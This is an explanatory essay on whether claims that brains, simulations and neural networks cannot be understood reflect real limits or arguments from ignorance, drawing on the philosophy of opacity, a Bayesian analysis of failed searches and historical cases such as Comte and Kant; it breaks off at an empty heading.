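# Claims that complex systems cannot be understood: real limits or arguments from ignorance

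## What does it mean to say that a system cannot be understood?

Large computer programs, brains and artificial neural networks have so many interacting parts that no one person can follow everything that goes on inside them. Researchers who study such systems often say that they do not understand them yet. Some people go further and claim that nobody can understand them, which is an *unintelligibility claim*. Some of these claims reflect a real limit on human knowledge, while others are arguments from ignorance, which infer from the lack of an explanation that nobody could have one. The claims usually need to be made clearer before anyone can tell which kind they are.

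The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) that most computer simulations, programs that work through a model of, say, the climate or a galaxy step by step, run so quickly and in such detail that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the processes". According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. People also routinely call a large neural network a black box and conclude that no one can know why it gives the answers it gives.

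A neural network, the last example, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies every number x that reaches it by another number w, called a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed rule f to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The unit's output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer produces the result, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Programmers set the weights through *training*. They start with random weights, run the network on an example, and measure how far its output is from the output they wanted. Their software then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make that error larger or smaller, adjusts every weight slightly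 in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats the process with more examples, millions or billions of times. The result is a file of numbers, many billions of them in large models. Anyone who has the file can look up any number in it, but the file doesn't include an explanation of what each number is for.

### Five things the claim leaves open

All three examples leave the same five things open: who cannot understand the system, which question about it they cannot answer, what would count as understanding, at what level of description (how coarse or fine an account), and whether the claim is about today, any attempt with present methods, or every attempt anyone will ever make.

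The saying about the brain seems to be about one mind trying to understand all of itself, and perhaps no mind can. But thousands of neuroscientists with libraries and computers may together be able to work out and write down what none of them could keep in mind alone. Humphreys's claim is much stronger because it rules out groups as well as individuals. In the claim about the neural network, "no one" might mean a company's customers, its engineers, or specialists who can inspect every weight. The customers' confusion is very weak evidence that the specialists can't understand the network.

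A claim that a system cannot be understood also depends on which question about it supposedly cannot be answered. For a neural network, the question might be how it gets from a given input to its output, what in the world its internal features correspond to, or why training produced its particular weights. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes up a similar distinction from the philosopher Florian Boge, between having no insight into *how* a model operates and having no insight into *what* it represents. Greif points out that either can occur without the other. A model whose workings nobody can follow may still give predictions that make perfect sense, and a full view of its workings may not be enough to determine what it represents. For the brain, *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) cites the neuroscientist Gilles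 Laurent, for whom understanding the brain means understanding how the interactions and structure of its neurons generate its functions. Someone could fail to answer that large question and still explain very well how the eye detects an edge.

Humphreys uses a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg to show why the level of description matters. Suppose a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The result would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence, so the most detailed description would be the least useful. Claus Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) makes the point systematically for simulations. One run of a British climate model, HadCM3, gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. This result could be explained by the currents in the computer's wiring or by the individual computations,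 but Beisbart thinks both explanations are beyond any human being. A third explanation cites the starting state of the modelled ocean and atmosphere, the laws they follow, and the fact that the program solves its equations accurately enough. He says people can know this one. On his view, then, the claim that nobody can know why the simulation gave this result is true at the first two levels and false at the third.

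Humphreys wrote only about what is possible "in practice", which can change over time. Many simulations exist because mathematicians have no formula for the solution of the equations, so a computer has to approximate it. Humphreys grants that if someone invented the missing formula, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. His claim therefore depends partly on the mathematics known at the time, although it sounds like a claim about permanent limits of the human mind.

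The opposite claim is incomplete in the same way. Someone who says that the brain must be understandable, because it is only cells obeying physics, also has not specified who could understand it, in what respect, by what standard, at what level or by when.

### Prediction, control, mechanism, insight

The remaining question is what a person has to achieve to count as understanding something. The philosopher Henk de Regt proposes a criterion for science in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who pictures the gas in a sealed container as many fast-moving molecules sees at once that heating it makes them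 hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. She hasn't solved an equation and couldn't say how far the pressure rises, but the theory is intelligible to her by de Regt's criterion. To understand the phenomenon itself, scientists need an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) describes de Regt's criterion for intelligibility as an objective test that gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. Scientists who fail the test may still have an intelligible theory, so their failure doesn't show that the theory is unintelligible. *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses that, for de Regt, intelligibility depends on the people using the theory as well as on the theory itself. Because people acquire new skills, a theory that is unintelligible to them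 now may become intelligible later.

People can predict a system's behavior without understanding it. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from long records of earlier ones, with no idea of what the moon was doing. A scientist who reads a forecast off a machine is in a similar position. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, does connect understanding with prediction, describing it as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, but there the scientist, not a machine, uses the theory. People can also control a system without understanding it. Surgeons were putting patients to sleep with ether in the 1840s, long before anyone had a decent account of what it does to nerve cells.

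A *mechanism* requires more than either. Lord Kelvin, quoted in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), thought the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Carl Craver holds the modern version of this view for neuroscience, which de Regt contrasts with his own in *From Explanation to Understanding* (2019). Craver distinguishes models of how a thing might work from models of how it actually works, and sketches with gaps from complete accounts. He distrusts the feeling of understanding, which he thinks often misleads people, and he holds that there can be an explanation without understanding. On that view, a database could hold a complete and correct account of a brain that no living person could reason with. Neuroscientists would then have explained the brain by Craver's standard, but probably not by de Regt's.

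Each standard has a weakness that the other covers. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, one made up to fit the facts, seems able to meet all of de Regt's conditions. People can reason fluently with such a story even when it is wrong. An account of a mechanism, meanwhile, can be correct but impossible for anyone to use. For a claim about a particular system, it therefore seems sensible to ask for an account that people can reason with and that holds up when someone interferes with the parts it mentions.

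### Humphreys's two definitions, and the quarrel over them

The *opacity* of a system is its resistance to being known or understood by a given person or group. Most of the philosophical literature on opacity goes back to two definitions by Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a given moment exactly when X does not know all of "the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that moment. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all of those elements.

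Plain opacity is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) gives the example of bookbinding, which most of us know nothing about but could learn. Essential opacity is much closer to a claim that a system cannot be understood, because the obstacle comes from the kind of creature X is, so every creature of that kind faces it. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every step.

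Beisbart finds the definitions unclear and too narrow. They are unclear because they don't settle what counts as a "relevant element". If the elements are large parts of the computation, such as the state of the modelled climate at a given date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them, and the simulation is not opaque after all. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant. His deeper objection is that the definitions are too narrow, because someone could have all the knowledge Humphreys asks for and still not understand the simulation. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without grasping that the first value is the reason for the second. She may also be unable to say what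 would have happened if one step had gone wrong.

Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He leaves impossibility out of the definition because otherwise nobody could ever overcome opacity. Simulations are still opaque by this definition. People can know why HadCM3 gave 0.44 metres, in terms of its ocean and atmosphere, but to understand why, they would also have to infer what the figure would have been under, say, different assumptions about clouds, which is extremely hard.

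Susan's case shows that knowing all the steps is not enough for understanding. The physicist's case shows that it isn't necessary either, since she understands the gas in her container without knowing the path of a single molecule. These cases seriously weaken the common argument that no human could ever understand a neural network because no human could ever check all its billions of weights. It is true that no human could check them all, but the conclusion also requires some reason to think that the weights have no simpler description that a person could reason with.

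San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), complains that philosophers treat opacity as a yes-or-no matter when it comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one scientist than to another, and less opaque to the same scientist after a year's study. Essential opacity is then a floor, the lowest level of opacity an agent can reach given her abilities. That floor may be high or low, so a system can be essentially opaque in the strict sense, with some residue that no human will ever know, and people may still understand nearly everything about it that they care about.

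Humphreys, Beisbart and San Pedro all tie opacity to the agent. But Alvarado, in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from an agent's limitations or respond to changes in them, so those limitations cannot explain it. If he is right, some systems are opaque to any investigator, however clever. This is harder to establish than opacity to humans, because it requires an argument that holds for every possible investigator rather than facts about human memory, speed and lifespan.

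Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), are after something else. They accept that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans and ask whether scientists may believe the results anyway. They first restate opacity in terms of justification: a process is opaque to an agent who lacks access to the steps that justify its result and cannot survey them all. Their example of a transparent process is a tiny program that prints "hello world", run by someone who knows the processor's circuits and can account for every step. For anything much larger they turn to reliability. A scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time, and she can have evidence of that without looking inside. They list four sources of such evidence:

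1. tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
2. checks on whether differently built models agree;
3. the record of past successes and failures;
4. the judgement of experts, which they rate as weak on its own.

Each of these has to be reliable in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that the usual statistics of error may not apply to software, where a fault can lie on one path out of more than a hundred million, too many to test. Alvarado adds that opacity matters most when people want to know how a thing fails, and a good track record is little help with that. These are serious worries about trust, but a system's reliability does not show whether anyone can understand it. An engineer can be right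 to rely on a program that nobody understands, but that is no evidence that nobody could understand it.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), looked at systems that sort and rank people and things, such as credit scoring, spam filters and search engines, and separated three forms of opacity by their source. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. One is technical illiteracy: the people affected cannot read code. And one comes from machine learning itself, from the characteristics of the algorithms and the scale at which they have to run. A refused borrower may well face all three at once and sum them up by saying that nobody can understand the score. But a court order can deal with secrecy, and a course in programming with illiteracy. Only the opacity of scale and method could support a claim about everyone, including the people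 who built the system. (Julian Newman would object even there, for simulations at least: he blames their opacity on poor software engineering.)

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more radical objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to say whether any technical feature would make an algorithm interpretable. People who demand interpretability often want something else, such as a justified or non-discriminatory decision, and there may be other ways to get that. Greif likewise finds no agreed definition of opacity in the literature on AI, and reports one explanation, which is that opacity depends on the agent and the agents differ. Krishnan's objection seems right about the words on their own, but it has much less force against a claim that specifies who is to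 do what, because such a claim doesn't need the word "interpretable".

### A version someone could test

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that labels photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious, and a doctor says that nobody can understand it. A precise version of her claim might be that ten machine-learning researchers, given a year, today's methods, and full access to the weights and training data, cannot write a five-page account of how the network sorts moles by visible features such as colour, outline and symmetry that passes two tests. First, a dermatologist who has never seen the network's outputs must be able to use the account to predict its label for 90 out of 100 new photographs. Second, when the researchers alter a feature in a photograph, the dermatologist must be able to predict from the account whether the label will change, again nine times in ten.

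This specifies who, which question, what standard, what level and when. The numbers are arbitrary, and a stricter critic could raise them, but the choice of photographs matters more. If the network is usually right, a good dermatologist could match its labels just by knowing about moles, so half of the hundred photographs should be cases that the network got wrong, with the two labels equally common among them. Her own diagnosis would then predict the network's label no better than a coin toss, and only the account could help her do better.

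If one team succeeds, it refutes the claim. If the team fails, the claim stands, but only for ten people working for one year with the methods they had. The doctor may still be right that nobody will ever understand the network, though she would need a further argument to show that.

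## When does failing to explain something show that it cannot be explained?

If ten researchers spend a year on the hospital's mole-sorting network and fail to write an account that passes the doctor's two tests, she may conclude that none exists. As with any argument from a lack of evidence, the strength of her conclusion depends mostly on how likely the researchers were to find such an account if there was one.

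### From Locke to Walton

John Locke named the argument from ignorance in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690), as one of four sorts of argument that people use to persuade others or at least silence them. In an *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, a speaker demands that his opponent either accept his proof or produce a better one. Locke replied that another man is not shown to be right "because I know not a better". The opponent may simply be ignorant, and his ignorance has no bearing on the matter in dispute.

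The modern meaning of "argument from ignorance" differs from Locke's. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out that Locke never mentioned inferring that something is false because there is no evidence for it. Locke was complaining about an unfair move in debate, in which someone makes a claim and leaves the other side to do the proving. Textbooks now use the name for an inference that a person can make alone. The website Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives its two forms: there is no evidence for p, so p is false, and there is no evidence against p, so p is true.

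You can't tell from the form of such an argument whether it is any good. Wagemans, in *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), compares two old arguments that have the same form but contradict each other. The first is that God exists because nobody has ever proved that he doesn't, and the second is that God does not exist because nobody has ever proved that he does. In the same way, one could argue that the brain cannot be explained because nobody has explained it, or that it can be explained because nobody has shown that it is inexplicable.

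Many logic textbooks treated every argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote about the subject for more than thirty years, disagreed. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, he holds that people are right to use such arguments in everyday life, although he also discusses cases where they did great harm, such as the Salem witch trials.

### "If it were true, we would know"

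*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) retells one of Walton's examples, about the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle. A passenger wants to know whether it stops at Hatfield. She finds no mention of Hatfield in the timetable and concludes that the train doesn't stop there. She has argued only from an absence, and her argument is sound because a timetable lists every stop.

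Walton's general scheme has two premises, that people would know A if it were true and that they do not know it. It concludes that A is not true. That conclusion is justified only if the first premise holds, as it does for the timetable but not for Aristotle, another of Walton's cases. Scholars know that some of Aristotle's works are lost, so a subject's absence from the surviving works doesn't show that he never discussed it.

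Hinton thinks the timetable example shouldn't count as an argument from ignorance, because someone with a complete list isn't ignorant of anything relevant. That seems to be mostly a dispute about the name. His version of the first premise is more useful, since it requires only that we could reasonably expect reliable evidence to be available to us if the claim were true.

Fallacy Files argues that there is no Loch Ness monster because we would have undeniable evidence by now if a large, unfamiliar animal lived in the loch, and we have none. A reader objected that people had long denied the existence of large deep-sea squid for the same reason, and the squid turned out to be real. The site replied that the argument makes its conclusion probable, not certain. The two cases also differ, as the reader himself noticed, because Loch Ness is far smaller than the oceans and people have searched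 it very thoroughly. The argument was much weaker for the squid because nobody could have expected to find them.

To conclude that the mole network cannot be explained, the doctor needs the premise that if anyone could explain it, someone would have done so by now. She has no complete list of possible explanations to check, but an incomplete record can still be informative. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organizer of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. In between, your confidence that he is coming should grow with the number of replies.

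To test whether people reason in this way, researchers asked 72 undergraduates to rate how convincing they found arguments about a train, a library book, a hospital procedure and a secret treaty, from 0 to 10. Arguments from what a record didn't mention always got lower ratings than arguments from what it stated, but the gap varied with the record. In the library case, the students were more convinced that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing (average 6.2) than that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as on the shelf (4.0). The ratings are evidence only of how people judge such arguments, though they fit the view that neither form is always a fallacy.

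### What a failed search is worth

Because arguments from ignorance can be stronger or weaker, Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, analyse them with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. They conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak because our tests would probably not detect ghosts, and ghosts were unlikely to begin with. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" can be strong if the trials were good.

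The same treatment works for explanations. Let U be the claim that no explanation of the required kind exists, and let u be the probability of U before anyone searches. The *miss rate* m is the probability that a search finds no explanation although one exists. The *false-find rate* f is the probability that a search reports an explanation although none of the required kind exists. A search can then come up empty in two ways. Either there is nothing to find and the researchers don't fool themselves, which has probability (1 − f)u, or there is an explanation and they miss it, which has probability m(1 − u). The probability of U after a failed search is the first of these as a share of the total:

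P(U) = (1 − f)u / [(1 − f)u + m(1 − u)]

A failed search is stronger evidence that a system has no explanation when the search would have been more likely to find one if it existed. Suppose u is 0.2 and f is 0, so that researchers never report an explanation that isn't there. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 have no explanation and 800 have one. If the miss rate is 0.9, researchers fail on all 200 and also on 720 of the 800. Only 200 of these 920 failures involve systems with no explanation, so a failure raises the probability of U from 0.2 to only 0.22. If the miss rate is 0.1, they fail on the 200 and on only 80 of the 800, and the probability rises to 200/280, or 0.71.

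When nobody has searched, m is 1 and f is 0, so the formula gives u unchanged. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, makes this point against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If you look for bear tracks around your cabin and find none, that is some evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely if one has. Seeing no tracks is no evidence if you didn't look, or if you are staying with a friend who always covers them up, because you would see none whether or not a bear had visited. Trade secrets have the same effect on explanations. If a company's engineers understand its credit-scoring program perfectly well but aren't allowed to publish, the lack of a published explanation is what one would expect whether or not an explanation exists.

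The false-find rate matters too. A method with a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-find rate of 0.9 produces an explanation nine times in ten, whether or not one exists, so its failures leave the probability of U unchanged at 0.2.

People may disagree about u, the probability they assign to U before the attempt. With a miss rate of 0.1, a failure raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.71 for one person, but only from 0.01 to 0.09 for another. They can still agree on the strength of the evidence, because the failure multiplies the odds of U by (1 − f)/m, which is 10 for both of them.

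### When many people have failed

People who claim that a system cannot be understood usually point to generations of able people who have tried, rather than to a single failure. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, people were more convinced by fifty tests than by one. This is reasonable only if the searches can fail independently of one another.

If fifty independent searches each have a miss rate of 0.9, and u is 0.2 and f is 0 as before, the probability that they all miss an existing explanation is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and the probability of U rises to 0.98. Now suppose that all fifty teams use the same method, and that an explanation, if one exists, has a 0.8 probability of involving concepts the method cannot express. Otherwise, each team has an even chance of finding it. A single search still has a miss rate of 0.9, but the fifty together have a miss rate of about 0.8, because the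 later teams cannot express those concepts either. The probability of U then rises only to 0.24.

Fifty failed attempts to explain something can be nearly conclusive evidence that it cannot be explained, or almost no evidence, depending on how different the attempts were. A failure by a team with a new instrument or a new branch of mathematics should generally count for more than another failure by people who trained in the same laboratory as earlier teams.

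In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when evidence was highly expected. He argues that this view does not fit the sciences of the distant past, since paleogeologists appeal to missing evidence although they seldom have high hopes of finding any. He suggests they do so because it helps them investigate further, related hypotheses. The objection is fair against that view, but it is less of a problem for the formula, under which a failed search still counts a little even with a miss rate of 0.9. His suggestion is still useful, because after such a search the more interesting hypotheses are often about the method, such as that it looks at the wrong level of description.

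### How to measure the miss rate

Researchers can measure a method's miss rate, or how often it fails to find an explanation that exists, with a *ground-truth test*, in which they try the method on systems whose workings are already known. Two researchers ran such a test when they applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Nobody can measure the miss rate on the disputed system itself, because that would require knowing whether it has an explanation.

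For the mole network, a second team could choose thirty simple rules, such as "suspicious if the outline is ragged and there are more than two colours". For each rule, they would train a network on labels that follow it and check that the network also follows it on new photographs. They would then give all thirty networks to the ten researchers without revealing the rules. If the researchers recover 27 of the rules, the miss rate is about 0.1. The second team could also include networks trained to memorize labels assigned by coin toss. Those networks have no explanation in terms of colour, outline and symmetry, so every such explanation the researchers offer raises the estimated false-find rate.

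A small test leaves a lot of room for error. Even a method that succeeds on twenty known systems out of twenty could, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, have a miss rate as high as 0.14. A bigger problem is that known systems are often known because they are small or were designed to be understood. The method will probably miss more often on the hospital's network than on thirty toy systems with simple rules, so the test would make the miss rate look too low, and a failure on the real network would seem to be stronger evidence than it is. The miss rate can also look too low if researchers already know how a test system works, since they may recognise the answer in results that would have meant nothing to someone else.

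So the doctor can't simply use the 0.1 failure rate from the toy networks to conclude that the probability is 0.71. But if the researchers had recovered only three of the thirty rules, she would know that their failure on her own network was almost no evidence that it can't be explained.

### A proof, or a bound on the agent

A proof that no explanation of the required kind exists can also support a claim that a system is unintelligible, without any appeal to failed searches. For two thousand years, people failed to find a method for dividing any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. Pierre Wantzel settled the matter in 1837 by proving that no such method exists. Such a proof rules out every possible attempt, including those nobody has thought of. But it has to be about the system and the standard of understanding in question, and impossibility theorems are often about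 something else.

The other way is to find a limit on the agent and show that the task exceeds it. For example, Locke said that a long mathematical demonstration may be too hard for people who cannot "exactly carry so many particulars orderly in their heads", even though they could easily follow each step on its own. This limit is a known fact about human memory and doesn't depend on anyone having tried and failed. But the limit must still hold when the agent has tools, and pencil and paper help a great deal with long demonstrations.

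An argument that a system is too complex for someone to understand needs two figures, how much that person can do and how much the task requires. People tend to leave out the second. A person who read one weight per second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years to read a network of 100 billion weights. This shows that nobody can read all the weights, but it doesn't show that nobody can understand the network, because understanding it may not require reading them all.

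We can sometimes calculate both how much information an explanation needs and how much it can hold. Suppose somebody had labelled a million photographs by tossing a coin, and the task were to write a five-page account from which a reader could recover the labels. Five pages of ordinary text come to about 15,000 characters, which a computer can store in 120,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices. The labels take up a million bits, and even an account that got only nine in ten of them right would need about 530,000. So for almost any such list of labels, no five-page account will do. The argument works because coin tosses follow no pattern. To apply it to a network that has learned to sort real moles, somebody would first have to show that the network's labels have no pattern either, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

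### Incredulity, simplicity and moving standards

People sometimes decide that something can't be explained without looking for an explanation, because they can't imagine one. Bebbington, in *I Don't Believe It!*, states the hidden premise of this argument from incredulity, which is that if something were true, I should be able to imagine how it is true. Few people would accept that premise if they saw it stated. His main example is the biochemist Michael Behe, who argued in 1996 that undirected evolution couldn't have produced the flagellum, the tail some bacteria use to swim, because it would be useless with any part missing. Behe compared the flagellum to a mousetrap, and several people then showed how a mousetrap could work with fewer parts.

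Behe's defenders reply that biologists as a community, and not only Behe, have failed to show how the flagellum arose. That is a better argument because it appeals to a failed search, and we can ask how likely that search was to miss an explanation that exists. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to picture an explanation is also searching, but for anything complicated they would almost certainly fail to find one even if it existed.

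People can mistake the lack of a method for a limit of the human mind. For example, Locke says that before the discovery of algebra, people were amazed by some proofs of the ancient mathematicians and could hardly help thinking that finding them was "something more than human".

Other people reject explanations they have been given. In a blog post, Stucchio describes the "complexity copout", the argument that a theory must be wrong because it is simple and the system it describes is complex. This wrongly assumes that a theory must share the properties of its subject. Thermodynamics describes a gas of 10²³ particles well with a handful of quantities. Stucchio makes the same point about randomness. If a loaded coin comes up heads 70 per cent of the time, a gambler who imitates it by betting at random, on heads 70 per cent of the time and on tails otherwise, wins 58 per cent of his bets, while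 one who always bets on heads wins 70 per cent.

A theory can be too simple. Stucchio used to believe that house prices in big cities rose because building couldn't keep up with population, until somebody told him that London's population was falling while its prices rose. This was a good objection because it named a fact that contradicted the theory. Likewise, a critic who thinks a short account of the mole network is too simple should be able to produce a photograph for which the account gives the wrong label.

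The complexity copout also undermines the unintelligibility claim it is meant to support. Suppose a critic rejects every account short enough for a person to grasp because it is short, and every longer one because nobody can grasp it. Then no search could succeed by the critic's standards, even if the system could be understood. The miss rate is 1, so no number of failed searches is evidence for the claim.

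Something similar happens when someone changes the standard of understanding midway through an argument. A sceptic says that nobody understands how the eye detects an edge. A neuroscientist describes the cells involved and how they are connected, and the sceptic replies that this is only a mechanism, not real understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* would class this as equivocation, in which a word changes meaning during an argument. Palomar College's *Ad Ignorantiam (Appeal to Ignorance)* notes a related trick, in which people insist on an inappropriately strong standard of proof so that they can say no one knows something. The sceptic is free to ask for more than a mechanism, but then he is making a new claim, and failures to find a mechanism are no longer the relevant evidence. In the formula, he has changed U and has to estimate u, m and f again. Enthusiasts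 make the opposite change when they promise a mechanism, deliver accurate predictions, and call the result understanding.

### The optimist's version

An optimist says that we can expect to understand the brain because nobody has proved it to be beyond understanding. Adler (1997), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, breaks arguments of this sort into steps: nobody has disproved p, so p is possible, so we shouldn't reject it, so we should keep an open mind about it, and so it is reasonable to believe it.

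Adler argues that the first slip is a change in the meaning of "possible". At the start it means only that p is consistent with what we know, which is true of many silly ideas. Later it means that p has a serious chance of being true. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, a juror reluctant to convict asks the others to suppose that they are wrong. Another replies that you can suppose anything, even that the building will fall on his head. Adler sides with the second juror, since merely supposing something gives no reason to take the possibility seriously. The second slip comes at the end, when the argument moves from keeping an open mind about p to believing it. For example, we have no reason to believe that the number of stars is even, although nobody has disproved it.

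The optimist could repair her argument by adding that if the brain were unintelligible, somebody would have proved it by now. This is the timetable premise again, and it is implausible for most real systems. Few people have tried to prove that a particular brain or program is unintelligible, and it is often unclear what the proof would look like. The lack of a proof is therefore usually weak evidence, about as weak as the lack of an explanation after a poor search.

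Her case is stronger if she can point to an explanation that someone has found, but how much stronger depends on the false-find rate. Let u be 0.2 again, so that the system has a 0.8 probability of being intelligible. If a method with a miss rate of 0.5 and a false-find rate of 0.25 reports an explanation, that probability rises only to 0.89. If the false-find rate were zero, it would rise to 1.

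Someone who gives up both arguments doesn't have to pick a side. According to Wagemans, the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst think people fall for arguments from ignorance partly because they assume a discussion must end with one side being right, and forget that they can take no position. For many complex systems, taking no position is probably the sensible choice for now.

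### Who has to prove it

Each side tends to say that the other has the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues doubt that the burden of proof explains what is wrong with a bad argument from ignorance. Accusing a believer in ghosts of shifting the burden assumes that the lack of a disproof is a poor reason to believe in ghosts, without explaining why. Their objection seems right about belief. But people often have to act before they know, and then what they assume in the meantime matters a great deal.

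In Walton's example, it may be prudent to assume that a gun is loaded if you don't know that it isn't. Hinton objects that we infer only that the gun might be loaded, and then act as though it were. The objection seems correct, and it explains how the stakes can change the burden of proof without changing the evidence. Similarly, on van Eemeren and Grootendorst's account, a criminal court that acquits someone for lack of evidence has concluded only that his guilt is unproven. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* goes further and treats some arguments from ignorance as cogent even when we wouldn't know if their conclusions were false.

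Scientists also set a burden of proof. When they test whether a drug works, they usually assume it makes no difference unless strong evidence shows otherwise. *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) observes that requiring a very high level of proof puts a heavy burden on whoever claims there is a difference.

Anyone who appeals to the stakes has to specify whose stakes they mean. In the 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy listed a man as a Communist in the State Department because nothing in the files disproved his Communist connections. Walton condemns this partly because such an accusation had serious consequences for the accused. Wagemans points out that Walton leaves out the consequences if there really were Communists in the government, and that he gives no rule for which consequences to count or how to weigh them. This is a real gap in Walton's account, but it doesn't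 justify McCarthy's accusation, because the files offered no reason to think that the man was a Communist.

Once people have decided which losses to count, they can calculate when to treat a system as unintelligible. Let L be the loss from treating a system as intelligible when it isn't, and C the loss from treating it as unintelligible when it is intelligible. Treating it as unintelligible leads to a smaller average loss whenever P(U) is greater than C/(C + L). Suppose the hospital thinks relying on a network nobody can explain would be ten times as bad as needless caution, such as having a dermatologist check every label. Its threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. After a poor search has raised P(U) to 0.22, the hospital should keep the dermatologist, although it believes the network can probably be explained.

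For a foundation that pays for research, the more expensive mistake may be the opposite one. A grant to study an unintelligible network wastes some money, while refusing to fund work on an intelligible one could lose an explanation worth ten times as much. The foundation should then keep paying until P(U) passes 10/11, or about 0.91, so it should fund the work at both 0.22 and 0.71. Even if the hospital and the foundation agree completely about the evidence, people who want the hospital to rely on the network have to show that someone can explain it, while people who want the foundation to stop the research have to show that nobody can.

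## How have earlier claims of permanent ignorance fared?

The claim that nobody will ever understand a system is a prediction. People have made similar predictions about many subjects, and scientists later refuted some of them, so we can see what was wrong with the reasons people gave.

### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but could never study "by any means whatsoever, their chemical or mineralogical structure" (translation from UNLV's *Auguste Comte portrait*). He reasoned that we can learn about stars only by looking at them. Chemists of his day found out what a substance contained by heating, dissolving or weighing it, and nobody could get a sample of a star.

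In 1859, two years after Comte died, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen were studying the light that heated elements give off. A prism spreads this light into bright lines, and each element has its own pattern. Kirchhoff found that a cooler vapour of an element absorbs light at the same wavelengths. Two of the hundreds of dark lines in the sun's spectrum lie exactly where sodium has its bright yellow ones, so he concluded that the sun's atmosphere contains sodium. In 1868 astronomers saw a line in the sun's light that matched no known element. They named the new element helium, and chemists didn't isolate it on Earth until 1895.

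Comte was nearly right that we can only look at the stars, since spectroscopy, as UNLV points out, is itself a kind of visual observation. But he wrongly assumed that he already knew everything looking could reveal. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped more than 500 of the dark lines in the sun's spectrum around 1814, so the evidence was available when Comte wrote, but nobody knew what it meant. In effect, Comte concluded that no method would ever work because he couldn't think of one that would.

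### A Newton for a blade of grass

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain how even a blade of grass arises from natural laws that nobody designed for the purpose. We can understand a watch from its parts, which existed before the watch did. But the parts of a plant produce and maintain one another, as the roots and leaves do by feeding each other. Kant thought humans could make sense of this only by thinking of it as planned. He left open whether blind laws could produce grass, but held that we could never understand how they did, though a different kind of mind might.

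Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and the biologist Ernst Haeckel later announced that Darwin was the Newton Kant had ruled out. Darwin did refute Kant on how the parts of a plant came to fit together. In each generation, the plants whose parts happen to work together better leave more offspring, so natural selection can produce something that looks planned without a plan. But selection can only begin once there are living things that reproduce. Darwin said very little about how the first of them arose from lifeless matter, and biologists still have no complete account of it, so Kant has not been refuted on that point.

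### The flagellum

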